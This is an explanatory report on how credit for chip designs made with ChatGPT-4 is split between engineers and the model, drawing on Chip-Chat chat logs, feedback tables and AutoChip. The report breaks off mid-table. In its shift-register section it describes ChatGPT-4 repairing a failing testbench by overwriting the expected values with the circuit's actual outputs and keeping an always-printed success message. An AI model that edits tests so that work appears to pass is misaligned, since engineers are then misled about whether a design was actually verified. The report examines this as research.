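# Who Designed the Chip? Dividing Credit Between Engineers and Language Models in Conversational Chip Design

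## How a chip is designed and which jobs can be credited

In conversational chip design, an engineer chats with a large language model, which writes code in a hardware description language (HDL), and other software builds a digital circuit from that code. In spring 2023 a team from New York University and the University of New South Wales used this method to produce a small processor and sent the finished layout to be manufactured, a step called tapeout. Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023) described the result in *Chip-Chat* as, to their knowledge, "the world's first wholly-AI-written HDL for tapeout". That claim is fairly narrow, since it credits AI only with writing the code. Some announcements of chips made this way have gone further and credited AI with the design. Whether either claim holds depends on what else goes into a chip besides the code, and on who did that work.

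### From a requirement to a simulation

A digital design starts as a requirement in ordinary language, such as "add two numbers between 0 and 255 and show the total, or show 255 if the total is higher." An engineer turns this into a specification by deciding what the requirement leaves open, such as how many wires carry each number. For a processor, the main part of the specification is the instruction set (ISA), which lists the instructions the processor can execute and how each is encoded in bits. A designer might decide that a byte beginning with 010 means "add" and that its other five bits give a place in memory. Five bits can distinguish only 32 places, so this decision limits the memory an instruction can reach.

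The engineer then writes the design in a hardware description language, very often Verilog. A first attempt at the adder could look like this:

```verilog
module adder (
  input  wire [7:0] a,
  input  wire [7:0] b,
  output wire [7:0] sum
);
  assign sum = a + b;
endmodule
```

Each `[7:0]` stands for a bundle of eight wires. The `assign` line describes permanent circuitry whose output always follows its inputs, although it looks like a step in a program. Larger designs also contain registers, which hold a value until the next tick of a clock. Designers describe the registers and the logic between them and let software choose the individual gates. This level of detail is called the register-transfer level, or RTL, and engineers often call the code itself "RTL".

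A simulator is a program that works out how the circuit would behave if someone built it. The code that feeds inputs to the simulated design and checks its outputs is a testbench. One check on the adder, in Python, takes four lines:

```python
dut.a.value = 20
dut.b.value = 30
await Timer(1, units="ns")
assert dut.sum.value == 50
```

If the output is anything but 50, the test fails. Both snippets are simplified from the starter template of Tiny Tapeout, a low-cost manufacturing service. The template's sample design is also an adder, and its only test checks that 20 plus 30 is 50. After a failure, the engineer can open the waveforms, a chart of every signal over time, and look for when a wire took the wrong value. Tholin recommends this in *Testing your design*, a guide for the service's users. A processor needs much more testing than one sum. A team may run whole programs on the simulated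 design and compare its behaviour with that of a reference model, a trusted program that the design must match, such as Spike, a simulator for the RISC-V instruction set. Designers can also load a design onto an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, before or instead of manufacturing it.

### From Verilog to a layout

Synthesis then translates the Verilog into a gate-level netlist, which lists standard cells and how they connect. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits such as an AND gate or a one-bit register. A floorplan sets the area, the pins and the power lines, and placement gives every cell a position. Another step builds the branching wires that carry the clock to all the registers, and routing draws the remaining connections in metal. The result is a GDSII file, which holds the shapes the factory must print on each layer. Before tapeout, further programs check that the shapes meet the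 factory's rules and that the layout still matches the netlist.

None of these steps needed a language model in 2023. OpenLane, an open-source package, runs the whole chain with conventional programs: Yosys does the synthesis, OpenROAD handles everything from floorplan to routing, Magic writes the GDSII file, and Netgen compares the layout with the netlist. According to OpenLane's documentation, the user controls them all through a single configuration file. OpenLane's first version was used for nearly every open-source design on the manufacturing runs that Google sponsored, according to the *Frequently-Asked Questions (FAQ)* of its successor, LibreLane.

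Tiny Tapeout even automated starting these tools. Its template contains scripts that build the layout whenever a designer uploads new code, then repeat the testbench on the netlist. Tholin notes that this second test can expose faults that simulating the Verilog missed. The template's configuration file lists a few settings that a designer may want to change, such as the clock period and how tightly to pack the cells, and contains a warning against changing the rest.

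So neither the engineer nor the model decided where any gate went on a chip from this service. A claim that a language model designed such a chip can only be about the specification, the Verilog and the testing. Researchers have since tried models on the later steps. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (Xu, Schwachhofer et al., 2025) lists several attempts, including MCP4EDA, in which a model runs the Verilog-to-layout tools and revises their scripts based on the results. Even there, the older programs still do the placing and routing.

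### How a university group could afford a chip in 2023

Designing for a factory requires its process design kit, the data on what the factory can make and how its cells behave. Factories had shared these kits only under long legal agreements. *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (Gaber, 2025) reports that in late 2019 Google led the release of the first open kit that anybody could use to make real chips without such an agreement. The kit was for a 130-nanometre process at the American manufacturer SkyWater. Efabless added OpenLane and a standard frame in which users could place their own circuits.

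Manufacturing was still expensive. A full place on one of Efabless's shared production runs cost about $10,000, according to Tiny Tapeout's note on its history. Matt Venn, who taught a chip design course, started Tiny Tapeout in 2022 to split one place among a few hundred people. For the third run, in March 2023, it cost $25 to submit a design, or $100 plus shipping to receive the chip on a circuit board, according to the Hackster article *Matthew Venn Launches Tiny Tapeout 3*. Tiny Tapeout took submissions until 24 April, received 100, and filled the remaining space with 149 designs from the previous run. Universities supplied a quarter of the new designs, according to Tiny Tapeout's *TT03 closes with 100 submissions* (2023).

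The early conversational chips were shaped by limits that were in place before any model wrote code. For $100, each design got an area of 150 by 170 microns, room for about a thousand standard cells (Hackaday, 2023). Blocklove and colleagues had to work with eight input wires, including clock and reset, and eight output wires. The adder above would not have fitted, because it needs sixteen input wires; Tiny Tapeout added eight two-way pins in later versions. All the designs also shared one scan chain, a long line of registers that moved data bit by bit across the whole chip, so every design ran slowly however good its Verilog was.

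Sharing a chip also requires a wrapper, the outer module that connects a design to the pins or bus of the shared chip. Around the adder it could be a module with Tiny Tapeout's fixed pin names and one working line:

```verilog
adder my_adder (.a(ui_in), .b(uio_in), .sum(uo_out));
```

A wrapper may contain hardly any logic, but it is still Verilog. An engineer can write it by hand while a model writes everything inside it, so a claim that AI wrote "all the Verilog" may or may not include the wrapper.

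Efabless has since closed, and *Open Source Silicon Project Tiny Tapeout Hits Trouble*, also on Hackster, reported that the run then under way had stopped. Tiny Tapeout found other ways to get chips manufactured and was selling places again in 2026. FOSSi Foundation (2026), which now looks after OpenLane's successor, LibreLane, thanks Tiny Tapeout for still using LibreLane as the main route from code to layout.

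### Six jobs and one bug

The adder above has a bug, and the check with 20 and 30 does not catch it. Suppose the engineer adds a second check with 200 and 100, for which the specification demands 255. The simulator reports 44. Eight wires cannot represent 300, so the total wraps round, and 300 minus 256 is 44. The engineer works this out and tells the model to compute the sum with nine bits and stop at 255. The model replaces the `assign` line with two new ones:

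```verilog
wire [8:0] full = a + b;
assign sum = full[8] ? 8'd255 : full[7:0];
```

Now, whenever the total passes 255, the ninth wire switches on and the output becomes 255. Both checks pass, and the engineer declares the adder finished. The model wrote every line of the Verilog, but it did not detect the error before a person explained it. Accounting for both facts requires dividing the work more finely, into six jobs.

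| Job | What it consists of | Who did it for the adder |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | Deciding what the circuit must do | The engineer |
| Writing | Producing the Verilog | The model |
| Detecting | Finding that the behaviour is wrong | The simulator, on a test the engineer chose |
| Diagnosing | Working out the cause | The engineer |
| Repairing | Changing the code to remove the fault | The model, on the engineer's instructions |
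| Accepting | Judging that the design is good enough | The engineer |

The last column would have been different if the engineer had pasted in only the simulator's report, which gave the expected result as 255 and the actual result as 44. This is tool feedback, an error report from a compiler or simulator with no human explanation. A model that repaired the adder from it would also have earned credit for the diagnosis. Human feedback is a hint the engineer writes, ranging from the type of error to the exact fix. The corrected Verilog might be identical in every case, so nobody could tell from the finished file who did what.

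Detecting is the hardest of the six jobs to assign. A simulator can reveal an error only if somebody chooses the inputs and knows the right answers, and the choice of inputs matters a great deal. The first version of the adder gives a wrong total for 32,640 of the 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, almost half, and still passes the check with 20 and 30. If one model writes both the design and the testbench, it can repeat the same misunderstanding in both. A model that had overlooked the rule about 255 might well write a check that expects 44, and the test would pass. Accepting also depends on testing, because someone has to decide which tests are enough. Testing every input is practical for a circuit as small as an adder, but not for a processor running programs.

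These jobs take up much of the effort on commercial projects. Verification, which means checking that a design does what it should, takes roughly half of project time according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people in the industry. Harry Foster, reporting on the 2022 round for the same company, found that verification engineers spend more time debugging than on any other activity. Even so, only 5% of chip projects succeeded with their first manufactured version, down from 14.4% in 2024 (Siemens EDA, 2026). Many of the respondents work on processors and AI accelerators far larger than the designs on a Tiny Tapeout chip, so these proportions may not apply to a student project. But on the projects they describe, someone who wrote all the Verilog and did nothing else would have left about half the work to other people.

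Official records of authorship are not detailed enough to divide credit between engineers and language models. Tiny Tapeout's submission form has one line for the author's name, and its index of the third run lists the Chip-Chat processor under Hammond Pearce, one of the four researchers, without mentioning a language model.

### What a chat log records

The chat log is usually the best evidence of how the work was divided. It contains the model's answers and the engineer's messages, where a message is one turn typed by the human. Papers also use the terms "prompts" and "iterations", which they may count differently. Some logs also record restarts, in which the engineer discards an answer and has the model generate another to the same message. *Data Repository for Chip-Chat* is unusually complete. It holds the annotated chats, a script that extracts figures from them, and the files needed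 to rerun the simulations and the layout. An outsider can use a log like that to see who first proposed an instruction, or whether the engineer named the cause of a bug or only reported a symptom.

For the adder, the log would contain one message about nine bits and one answer, whether the engineer needed one simulation or thirty to arrive at that message, and even if the engineer spent an afternoon following a wrong idea in the waveforms. Tiny Tapeout's scripts test each upload automatically, so some test runs leave records elsewhere, but runs on a private computer leave none unless the engineer keeps them. A restart shows that the engineer rejected an answer, but there may be no record of the reason.

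An engineer's messages can contain text that the model wrote. The model used in Chip-Chat had no access to its other conversations, so the engineer copied the growing specification into the first message of each new one. Blocklove and colleagues say the model had produced most of that text. Counting every character in the engineer's messages as the engineer's own writing would therefore give the engineer too much credit.

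The engineer's working hours are also missing. Blocklove and colleagues give a time budget of 22.8 hours for the processor, but this figure comes from a usage limit. ChatGPT-4 then allowed 25 messages every three hours, and 22.8 hours is the time needed at that rate for 190 requests (125 messages plus 65 restarts). The engineer may have worked for much longer or for less time.

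## Eight small circuits designed from scripted prompts

Before building the processor, Blocklove and colleagues on the Chip-Chat team ran a more controlled experiment. They fixed the opening prompts in advance, set rules for when the engineer could give a hint and how much it could reveal, and labelled each conversation with the level of help it had needed. In a free conversation, the engineer can help as much or as little as seems useful, and an outsider has to read the whole log to find out how much that was.

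The first version of *Chip-Chat*, from May 2023, included the experiment, but the published paper left it out. *Data Repository for Chip-Chat* lists the experiment's logs as additional data. Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2024) reported the experiment again in *Evaluating LLMs for Hardware Design and Test*, adding results from the finished chip.

### The circuits and the rules

The eight circuits were at the level of an undergraduate digital logic course. A shift register stores the last eight bits it received. A sequence generator puts out eight fixed values in order, and a sequence detector recognises eight fixed inputs. ABRO is a small state machine that switches on output O after inputs A and B have both arrived. A converter turns a five-bit number into decimal digits. A linear-feedback shift register (LFSR) feeds a combination of its bits back into its input to produce a sequence that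 looks random. The other two were a traffic light and a roller for dice with 4, 6, 8 or 20 sides. All eight had to share one place, with eight input wires, on a Tiny Tapeout chip. Three wires selected a circuit, which left five for each circuit's inputs, including clock and reset.

The engineer wrote all the specifications. Each conversation opened with the same few sentences, into which the engineer put the name of the circuit, its inputs and outputs, and any special requirement, such as the pattern to detect. A second prompt, identical every time, asked for a testbench that would check the results itself and report enough detail for someone to find an error. The model therefore wrote both the circuit and its tests. The engineer ran them in Icarus Verilog, an open-source compiler and simulator, and followed a ladder of feedback:

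| Level | When it applied | What the engineer sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | The code compiled and the simulation reported no errors | Nothing more |
| Tool feedback | The compiler or simulator reported an error | The error report and a request for fixes |
| Simple human feedback | The same error, or the same type of error, appeared three times | The type of Verilog problem that would cause it |
| Moderate human feedback | The error continued | More specific information to identify the error |
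| Advanced human feedback | The error still continued | The exact place of the error and how to fix it |

A run failed if advanced feedback did not remove the error, if the engineer had to write any Verilog, or if the conversation passed 25 messages. The limit of 25 was based on ChatGPT-4's usage cap rather than the difficulty of the circuits. If the first design visibly missed the specification, the engineer could have the model regenerate it up to five times. When an answer broke off, the engineer asked the model to continue and joined the pieces by hand, without adding any code.

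These levels of feedback divide the six jobs differently. The engineer does part of the diagnosis when giving simple feedback and all of it when giving advanced feedback. Advanced feedback also requires the engineer to work out the repair, so the model only has to write it into the code.

### Results

Two of the four chatbots got no further than the first prompt, which asked for the shift register. Google's Bard kept getting the specification wrong; its last attempt had a data input eight bits wide instead of one. Hugging Face's HuggingChat produced nonsense after the opening lines of the module. Neither improved in five regenerations. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-3.5 went through the full set three times between 6 April and 12 May 2023.

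Each entry in the results below gives the level of feedback and the number of messages. A cross marks a circuit that passed its testbench but, in the researchers' judgement, did not meet its specification.

| Circuit | ChatGPT-4, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | ChatGPT-3.5, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift register | Tool, 3 | Tool, 9 | Advanced, 15 | Simple, 13 | Failed, 25 | Failed, 11 |
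| Sequence generator | Advanced, 14 | Tool, 4 | Advanced, 20 | Failed, 25 | Failed, 7 | Failed, 25 |
| Sequence detector | Failed, 24 | Simple, 9 | Tool, 13 | Failed, 21 | Simple, 8 ✗ | Simple, 8 ✗ |
| ABRO | Failed, 16 | Advanced, 20 | Tool, 12 | Failed, 25 | Moderate, 15 | None, 3 ✗ |
| LFSR | Tool, 12 | Simple, 7 | Simple, 9 | Failed, 25 | Tool, 4 | Failed, 11 |
| Binary to decimal | Tool, 4 | None, 2 | Simple, 9 | Simple, 8 ✗ | Failed, 12 | Tool, 4 ✗ |
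| Traffic light | Tool, 4 | Simple, 12 | Tool, 5 | Failed, 25 | Failed, 13 | Failed, 18 |
| Dice roller | Simple, 8 ✗ | Simple, 9 | Simple, 18 ✗ | Moderate, 9 ✗ | Failed, 25 | None, 3 ✗ |

ChatGPT-4 produced a circuit that passed its testbench in 22 of 24 runs, and 20 of those circuits met the specification. Ten of the 24 runs passed without a human hint, one with no feedback and nine with only tool feedback. The other 12 passing runs needed hints, and in four of them the engineer had to give the exact fix.

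Descriptions of the experiment have given the model more credit than these numbers support. The 2023 and 2024 papers both state that most of the passing ChatGPT-4 runs required only tool feedback, but the count is 10 of 22, even including the run with no feedback. Xu and colleagues, who include Blocklove, wrote in 2025 that half the ChatGPT-4 runs needed no human feedback. That figure, 12 of 24, is right only if the two failures count as runs without human feedback. Those failures ended after 24 and 16 messages, below the limit. Under the rules, this means that either advanced feedback had not worked or the engineer would have had to write Verilog, and in both cases the engineer had very probably given hints already.

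ChatGPT-3.5 failed 14 runs, seven of them at the 25-message limit. Ten of its circuits passed their testbenches, but only three met their specifications, because the tests were too weak to find the faults in the other seven. Both of its runs with no feedback produced a wrong circuit, although they look like the best results possible.

The researchers acknowledge that three runs per circuit are too few for firm statistics. The same prompt could lead to very different conversations. ChatGPT-4 finished the shift register in three messages in one run, but another run took 15 and ended with the engineer stating the fix. The number of messages is a poor guide to how much the engineer contributed. One sequence detector took 13 messages with only error reports as feedback, while one LFSR took seven but needed a hint.

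Most of the repairs were to the testbenches. ChatGPT-4's circuits usually needed little or no change, according to Blocklove and colleagues, but it often used syntax that the simulator did not support, and it could take several messages to fix even a minor error. For the state machines, it could not write a proper test until the engineer had explained which state should follow which and what the output should then be. The engineer was in effect giving the model the right answers, and knowing those is a large part of detecting a fault. ChatGPT-4 probably deserves more credit for the circuits than the feedback levels suggest, and less for the testing.

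### A test corrected to match the circuit

The quickest of ChatGPT-4's runs with tool feedback was the first shift register, and Blocklove and colleagues printed the main parts of the conversation. The heart of the circuit is this:

```verilog
always @(posedge clk or negedge reset_n)
  if (!reset_n)          data_out <= 8'b0;
  else if (shift_enable) data_out <= {data_out[6:0], data_in};
```

At each clock tick, the last line drops the leftmost bit, moves the other seven one place left and puts the new bit on the right. The first test in ChatGPT-4's testbench held the input at 1, waited for eight ticks and immediately checked that the register held 10000000.

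That expected value is wrong, because a register that has taken in eight ones contains 11111111, whichever way it shifts. The value 10000000 would be correct if the input were a single one followed by seven zeros.

The simulator reported that it had received 01111111, which is not 11111111 either. The reason is the `<=` sign in the circuit. It tells the simulator to work out the new value at the tick but to store it only after the other code waiting for that tick has had its turn. The testbench was waiting for the same tick, so it read the register just before the eighth shift took effect. Starting from a register full of zeros, the values are:

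| Clock tick | Value the testbench can read at the tick | Value once the shift takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 00000000 | 00000001 |
| 2 | 00000001 | 00000011 |
| 7 | 00111111 | 01111111 |
| 8 | 01111111 | 11111111 |

The testbench had two faults, a wrong expected value and a check that came slightly too early. A correct fix would have changed the expected value to 11111111 and added a short delay before the check, leaving the inputs unchanged.

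Two more tests reported errors, each with an expected value of 10101010 and an actual output of 01010101. Below the three errors the simulator printed "All test cases passed!", because the testbench always printed that line at the end, regardless of the results. The engineer pasted in the whole output and asked for fixed code. ChatGPT-4 left the circuit unchanged and replaced each expected value with the actual output, so the expected value in the first test became 01111111. It also kept the success message. The errors disappeared and the run counted as a pass.

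Neither the engineer nor the model had worked out the right value from the specification. If the circuit had been faulty, the same repair would have written the fault into the test. The circuit was correct, but the evidence for that is the researchers' later review, because the test had been changed to match the circuit. The label "tool feedback" suggests that the model diagnosed the problem from an error report, but here it only copied a number from one. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about much newer systems, that tests and repairs can satisfy the available checks without capturing everything the designer intended.

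### Dice rollers on the finished chip

Two of ChatGPT-4's dice rollers passed their testbenches even though the circuits were faulty. Its first dice roller gave a 2 on the first roll and a 1 on every roll after that, whichever die the user selected. Its third gave varying results, but only from a small set of numbers that soon repeated. A test that checked only whether each result was a possible roll would have accepted both circuits. Catching the fault would have required comparing many rolls.

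The team sent the circuits from ChatGPT-4's first run to be manufactured, including the dice roller that kept giving 1. That run also included both of ChatGPT-4's failures, the sequence detector and ABRO, so only five of the eight circuits on the chip came from runs that had passed and met the specification. The results table does not show whether the two failures were due to the circuits or only to their testbenches.

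ChatGPT-4 also designed the wrapper that connected the eight circuits to the pins, but did not test it. According to *63 QTChallenges*, Tiny Tapeout's project page for the eight circuits, the wrapper was the only part with a human-made testbench, which used dummy circuits to check that circuit selection worked. The page cites the dice roller as the best example of inadequate testing.

When the chip came back, Blocklove and colleagues found that every circuit behaved as it had in simulation. This is good evidence that the layout and manufacturing preserved the Verilog, but it cannot show that the Verilog was right. An error in the Verilog, such as a dice roller stuck at 1, would appear in both the simulation and the chip.

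### AutoChip

In a run with only tool feedback, the engineer mostly copied and pasted, which a program can do. Thakur, Blocklove and colleagues (2023) asked in *AutoChip* whether they could remove the designer from the loop. Their program gives a model a description of a circuit, compiles and simulates the answer, and sends back any errors with a request for corrections, but no human hints. It stops when all the tests pass or after a set number of rounds, ten by default.

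The important difference from the scripted experiment is that AutoChip takes a finished testbench as input, along with the description, instead of having the model write the tests. The researchers used 120 problems from HDLBits, a website for practising Verilog, and rebuilt the site's hidden testbenches from the waveforms it shows to users. Each error report gave the inputs, the model's output and the correct output.

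One problem asked for a circuit that joins six 5-bit inputs, adds two ones at the end and splits the resulting 32 bits into four bytes. GPT-3.5's first attempt failed 25 of 26 tests. Its first three corrections moved the boundaries between the bytes, and each passed a few more tests. The fourth put the two ones in the right place, and all the tests passed. GPT-3.5 could not remove the errors by changing the expected values, as ChatGPT-4 had done with the shift register, because it did not control them.

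The feedback loop helped some models more than others. In the revised version of the paper, Thakur and colleagues report that GPT-4's success rate on a single try rose from 60.8% without feedback to 81.2% after five rounds. The rate for Code Llama, an open model from Meta, rose only from 35.3% to 36.2% after ten rounds. The highest rate, 89.19%, came from running GPT-3.5 first and sending its unsolved problems to GPT-4.

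Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues (2024) noticed that the first answer strongly affected whether a run would succeed, so in *Automatically Improving LLM-based Verilog Generation using EDA Tool Feedback* they changed how the program searches. In each round, the model now generates several candidates, and the program ranks those that run by the share of their outputs that are correct in the testbench, then continues from the best one. In a human conversation, the engineer decides whether to discard a poor answer and restart, but here the testbench results determine that as well as when the design is finished. Of the four models in this trial, only GPT-4o did consistently better with feedback than without.

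AutoChip removed the engineer from the conversation, but a person still had to decide beforehand what counted as correct. Xu and colleagues write that AutoChip "now requires" a good testbench from the user because the testbenches the models wrote were not good enough. The first version of AutoChip had also required one, so "now" marks a change from the scripted experiment.

Two of the 120 problems asked the model to write a testbench, and none of the code it produced for them compiled. Thakur and colleagues concluded that these models could not write useful verification code without human help. Other researchers later built *AutoBench*, a system in which a language model writes the testbench. It also starts from the finding that simply asking a model for a testbench seldom works. On 75 circuits with memory, its testbenches passed evaluation 3.36 times as often as the baseline method's.

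## QTcore-A1: who wrote the specification and the Verilog

For the processor, the Chip-Chat team dropped the scripted prompts and the escalating levels of feedback. One engineer developed the design with ChatGPT-4 in an open conversation, and could freely explain, object or start again. The engineer was Hammond Pearce, who submitted the processor to Tiny Tapeout as QTcore-A1, though Blocklove and colleagues identify him only as one of the paper's authors. Hertz (2023), in *Exclusive Interview*, quotes Pearce: "In 125 messages, I designed a processor" and then "I didn't even make the full specification."

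According to the paper, Pearce steered ChatGPT-4 and checked its output, partly by writing the tests. ChatGPT-4 had sole responsibility for the processor's Verilog and produced most of the specification. The team called the model a "codesigner" in the first version of the paper, then changed this to "design assistant" in the published version. The chat logs show where each Verilog module came from, so credit for the Verilog is fairly easy to check. It is harder to judge who deserves credit for the specification, because Pearce made some of the biggest decisions before the model had answered anything.

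### The first message

In a 55-word opening message to ChatGPT-4, Pearce proposed "a brand new microprocessor design", mentioned the limit of 1,000 standard cells, and concluded that they would have to restrict themselves to an 8-bit accumulator architecture with no multi-byte instructions. He then asked how to begin.

An 8-bit processor handles numbers one byte at a time. In an accumulator architecture, one register, the accumulator, takes part in nearly every calculation. To add two numbers, a program loads the first into the accumulator, adds the second from memory and stores the total. On the finished QTcore-A1 that takes three bytes:

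```
00001010   LDA 10   load the byte at address 10 into the accumulator
01001011   ADD 11   add the byte at address 11
00101100   STA 12   store the total at address 12
```

Each instruction needs only one address because the other number is always in the accumulator, so the instruction can fit into a single byte.

The team had two more requirements. The first was a single 32-byte memory for both the program and its data, which engineers call a von Neumann design. The second was a scan chain for all the processor's registers, separate from the one that ran through the whole Tiny Tapeout chip. The processor has only eight input wires, so the user loads a program through the scan chain. Switching it on turns the processor into one long shift register, and the user pushes the program in bit by bit. *RTL Locked QTCore-A1*, by Collini and Pearce, lists the bit order for a variant on the same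 chip, where the chain is 160 bits long and the first 24 bits hold the processor's internal state.

The small area did not dictate the architecture, although Pearce presented it that way. Tiny Tapeout's index for the same chip includes at least two 16-bit processors, William Moyes's M0 and Luke Wren's Whisk. So the first message contained design choices as well as the manufacturer's limits. Pearce left those choices out when he later told Hertz that he had simply asked for a processor and asked what he should do.

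Pearce also chose to ask for a "brand new" design, though he could have asked for a processor that ran an established instruction set such as RISC-V. He explained why in an interview with Efabless about the successor, QTcore-C1, for which he again wanted a new instruction set. Many RISC-V processors are available online, so GPT-4 might have reproduced a design it had already seen, and a new instruction set would force it to generalise.

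This precaution protects some parts of the processor better than others. No existing circuit could decode QTcore-A1's instruction bytes, so the model could not copy the decoder whole. But shift registers and adders look much the same in any processor, and accumulator machines are among the oldest computers, so ChatGPT-4 had very likely seen related designs. The rule against multi-byte instructions would have excluded RISC-V for QTcore-A1 anyway, since even the shortest RISC-V instructions take two bytes.

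### The instruction set

A 32-byte memory needs five-bit addresses. In a one-byte instruction, that leaves three bits to say what to do with the address, which gives eight patterns. The finished instruction set uses seven of them for instructions with an address and divides the eighth among all the others:

| Byte begins with | Instructions | Byte values used |
|---|---|---|
| 000 to 110 | Load, store, add, subtract, AND, OR and XOR, each with a memory address | 7 × 32 = 224 |
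| 1110 | Add a four-bit number contained in the instruction itself | 16 |
| 1111 | Sixteen instructions with no address or number, such as jump, shift and halt | 16 |

The total is 256, so every possible byte is a valid instruction. Pearce's constraints explain the general shape of this table, but they left much undecided, including which seven operations would get an address and all sixteen instructions that need no address.

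Some of the results are unusual. A branch, which jumps to another place in the program if a condition holds, can only go forward three places or back two. Going back two suits a program that waits for a button. The program loads the input, masks out the other bits, and returns to the load if the result is zero. The subroutine call instruction saves the return address in the accumulator, which Blocklove and colleagues admit is a little awkward. LDAR loads from the address in the accumulator, and the team used it to look up the pattern of lights for each digit on a seven-segment display.

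Blocklove and colleagues describe the instruction set as "co-created" over several iterations. They do not say whether Pearce or the model proposed each instruction, so finding out who thought of LDAR, for example, requires reading the chat log. Testing also shaped the final version. After running programs in simulation, the team changed the distance of forward branches from two places to three.

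### Carrying the specification between conversations

Pearce split the processor's design into parts and gave most of them their own conversation thread to stay within ChatGPT-4's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The team put this limit at about 16,000 characters. The first thread covered the specification, and others covered parts such as the registers, the memory and the control unit.

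The team calls the growing text that he copied into each new thread the "base specification". At first this was little more than the instruction set. As the work went on it came to include:

- the accumulator, the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, and the instruction register, which holds the current one
- the memory
- the arithmetic logic unit (ALU), which does the calculations
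- the control unit, which directs the other parts
- an overview of what the processor should do in each clock cycle

Pearce edited this text only lightly, but choosing what to carry over gave him a lot of control. ChatGPT-4 wrote 44,818 characters in the first thread, and Pearce's six messages in the next thread totaled 4,927, so he carried over at most about a ninth of what the model had written. He may have picked out the useful parts himself or asked the model to condense them. Either way, the model could no longer see any proposal he left out.

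### The conversation in numbers

These lengths come from a table in which Blocklove and colleagues list every topic of the conversation. The last column below, added for this report, gives Pearce's share of the characters in each topic.

| No. | Topic | Messages | Restarts | Pearce's characters | Model's characters | Pearce's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | Specification | 22 | 10 | 5,025 | 44,818 | 10% |
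| 01 | Register specification | 6 | 2 | 4,927 | 9,961 | 33% |
| 02 | Shift registers and memory | 5 | 5 | 5,444 | 9,468 | 37% |
| 03 | Clock cycle planning and ALU | 7 | 2 | 7,284 | 10,148 | 42% |
| 04 | Control signal planning | 13 | 21 | 9,205 | 20,364 | 31% |
| 05 | Control unit, state logic | 12 | 11 | 9,898 | 21,663 | 31% |
| 06 | Translating instructions for the ALU | 4 | 0 | 4,576 | 5,624 | 45% |
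| 07 | Control unit, output logic | 11 | 6 | 8,632 | 19,180 | 31% |
| 08 | Datapath components | 12 | 0 | 5,385 | 15,646 | 26% |
| 09 | Assembler in Python | 3 | 4 | 4,231 | 6,270 | 40% |
| 10 | Branch update, specification | 1 | 1 | 1,275 | 1,635 | 44% |
| 11 | Branch update, control unit | 2 | 2 | 3,743 | 3,969 | 49% |
| 12 | Branch update, datapath | 2 | 0 | 888 | 726 | 55% |
| 13 | Control unit bug fixing | 6 | 1 | 5,413 | 8,001 | 40% |
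| 14 | Memory-mapped components | 7 | 0 | 3,079 | 16,237 | 16% |
| 15 | Shift register bug fix | 2 | 0 | 985 | 2,593 | 28% |
| 16 | Datapath bug fixing and updates | 6 | 0 | 2,979 | 4,613 | 39% |
| 17 | Memory-mapped constants | 4 | 0 | 849 | 4,655 | 15% |
| 18 | ALU optimisation | 1 | 0 | 98 | 1,368 | 7% |
| | Printed totals | 125 | 65 | 83,916 | 206,939 | 29% |

The reported total of 125 messages seems to be off by one, since the messages in the table's rows add up to 126. The caption also gives 18 topics in 11 threads, while the rows contain 19 topics, 12 of which opened a new thread. The topics are numbered from 00 to 18, which explains the caption's count of 18. Leaving out one of the two single-message topics would give both 125 messages and 18 topics, but there would still be 12 threads, because both of those topics continued earlier threads. The printed totals for restarts and characters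 match the rows. The errors have no real effect on the division of credit, but they show that the counts aren't reliable enough to support an argument that depends on a difference of one or two messages.

Pearce contributed 83,916 of the 290,855 characters, or 29%. His share of the specification thread was only 10%, which fits his statement that he did not write the full specification.

Pearce's share of the text rises after that thread mainly because he started pasting in the base specification or Verilog that the model had written. His messages averaged 228 characters in the first thread and about 760 across all the later topics, and pasted text made up much of the increase. A message from topic 15, reproduced in the paper, contains a complete shift register by ChatGPT-4 and about 130 characters of Pearce's own words asking the model to fix it. The table counts the whole message as user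 text. In topic 12, Pearce's messages are even longer in total than the model's.

If Pearce had typed 228 characters of his own in every message, as he did in the first thread, he would have typed about 28,800 characters across his 126 messages. This rough correction, which excludes the rest of his text as pasted material, puts his share at about 12%. The true figure could well be higher, because his later requests may have needed more detail than his early questions.

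Even a perfect count of typed characters would be a poor measure of who made the decisions. The first message is about 320 characters, roughly 0.1% of the conversation, but it settled the word size, the architecture and the instruction length. ChatGPT-4's 44,818 characters in the first thread must have included a lot of explanation and many suggestions that never reached the chip.

The table also gives reason to doubt that the model kept track of the whole design. It lists the specification thread at almost 50,000 characters, about three times the context window the team had assumed, and six other threads at more than 16,000. ChatGPT shortened conversations that were too long, by a method that OpenAI had not described in detail. Late in these threads, the model was probably working from an incomplete version of its own proposals. Pearce could scroll back and read them, so keeping the parts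 consistent must have been partly his work.

### Answers that Pearce rejected

When an answer was poor, Pearce could either explain what was wrong or restart. Explaining let him keep the good parts of an answer, but it used up space in the context window. Blocklove and colleagues say choosing between the two takes professional judgement.

ChatGPT-4 generated 190 answers from 125 messages and 65 restarts, and Pearce discarded 34% of them. The discarded answers account for about a third of the paper's 22.8-hour time budget, since 125 requests would have taken only 15 hours at the permitted rate. The team estimated that without the usage limit, ChatGPT-4 could have generated everything in under 100 minutes, which matches 190 answers at about 30 seconds each. OpenAI released ChatGPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and Tiny Tapeout closed submissions on 24 April. That left less than six weeks, which was much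 longer than generating the answers took but not long for a first chip.

Pearce discarded 42% of the answers in topics 00 to 07, but only 15% from topic 08 onwards. Blocklove and colleagues attribute this to his growing experience with ChatGPT-4. That is plausible, but the tasks also changed. Topics 04, 05 and 07 dealt with the control unit and account for 38 of the 65 restarts. The control unit depends heavily on the new instruction set, so it was also one of the parts where existing designs could help the model least. However, translating the instructions for the ALU also depended on the instruction set, and Pearce accepted every answer there.

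In topic 04, Pearce rejected ten of ChatGPT-4's answers to a single message and kept the eleventh. ChatGPT-4 had just listed the signals that the control unit would need. Pearce called the list excellent and asked for the module definition in Verilog, meaning the names and widths of all the inputs and outputs, with a comment on the purpose of each. For every signal that controlled a multiplexer, a switch that selects one of several inputs, he also asked for the meaning of each possible value.

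That answer contains some careful work. One of its signals selects the next value of the program counter (PC):

| Signal | Next value | When the processor uses it |
|---|---|---|
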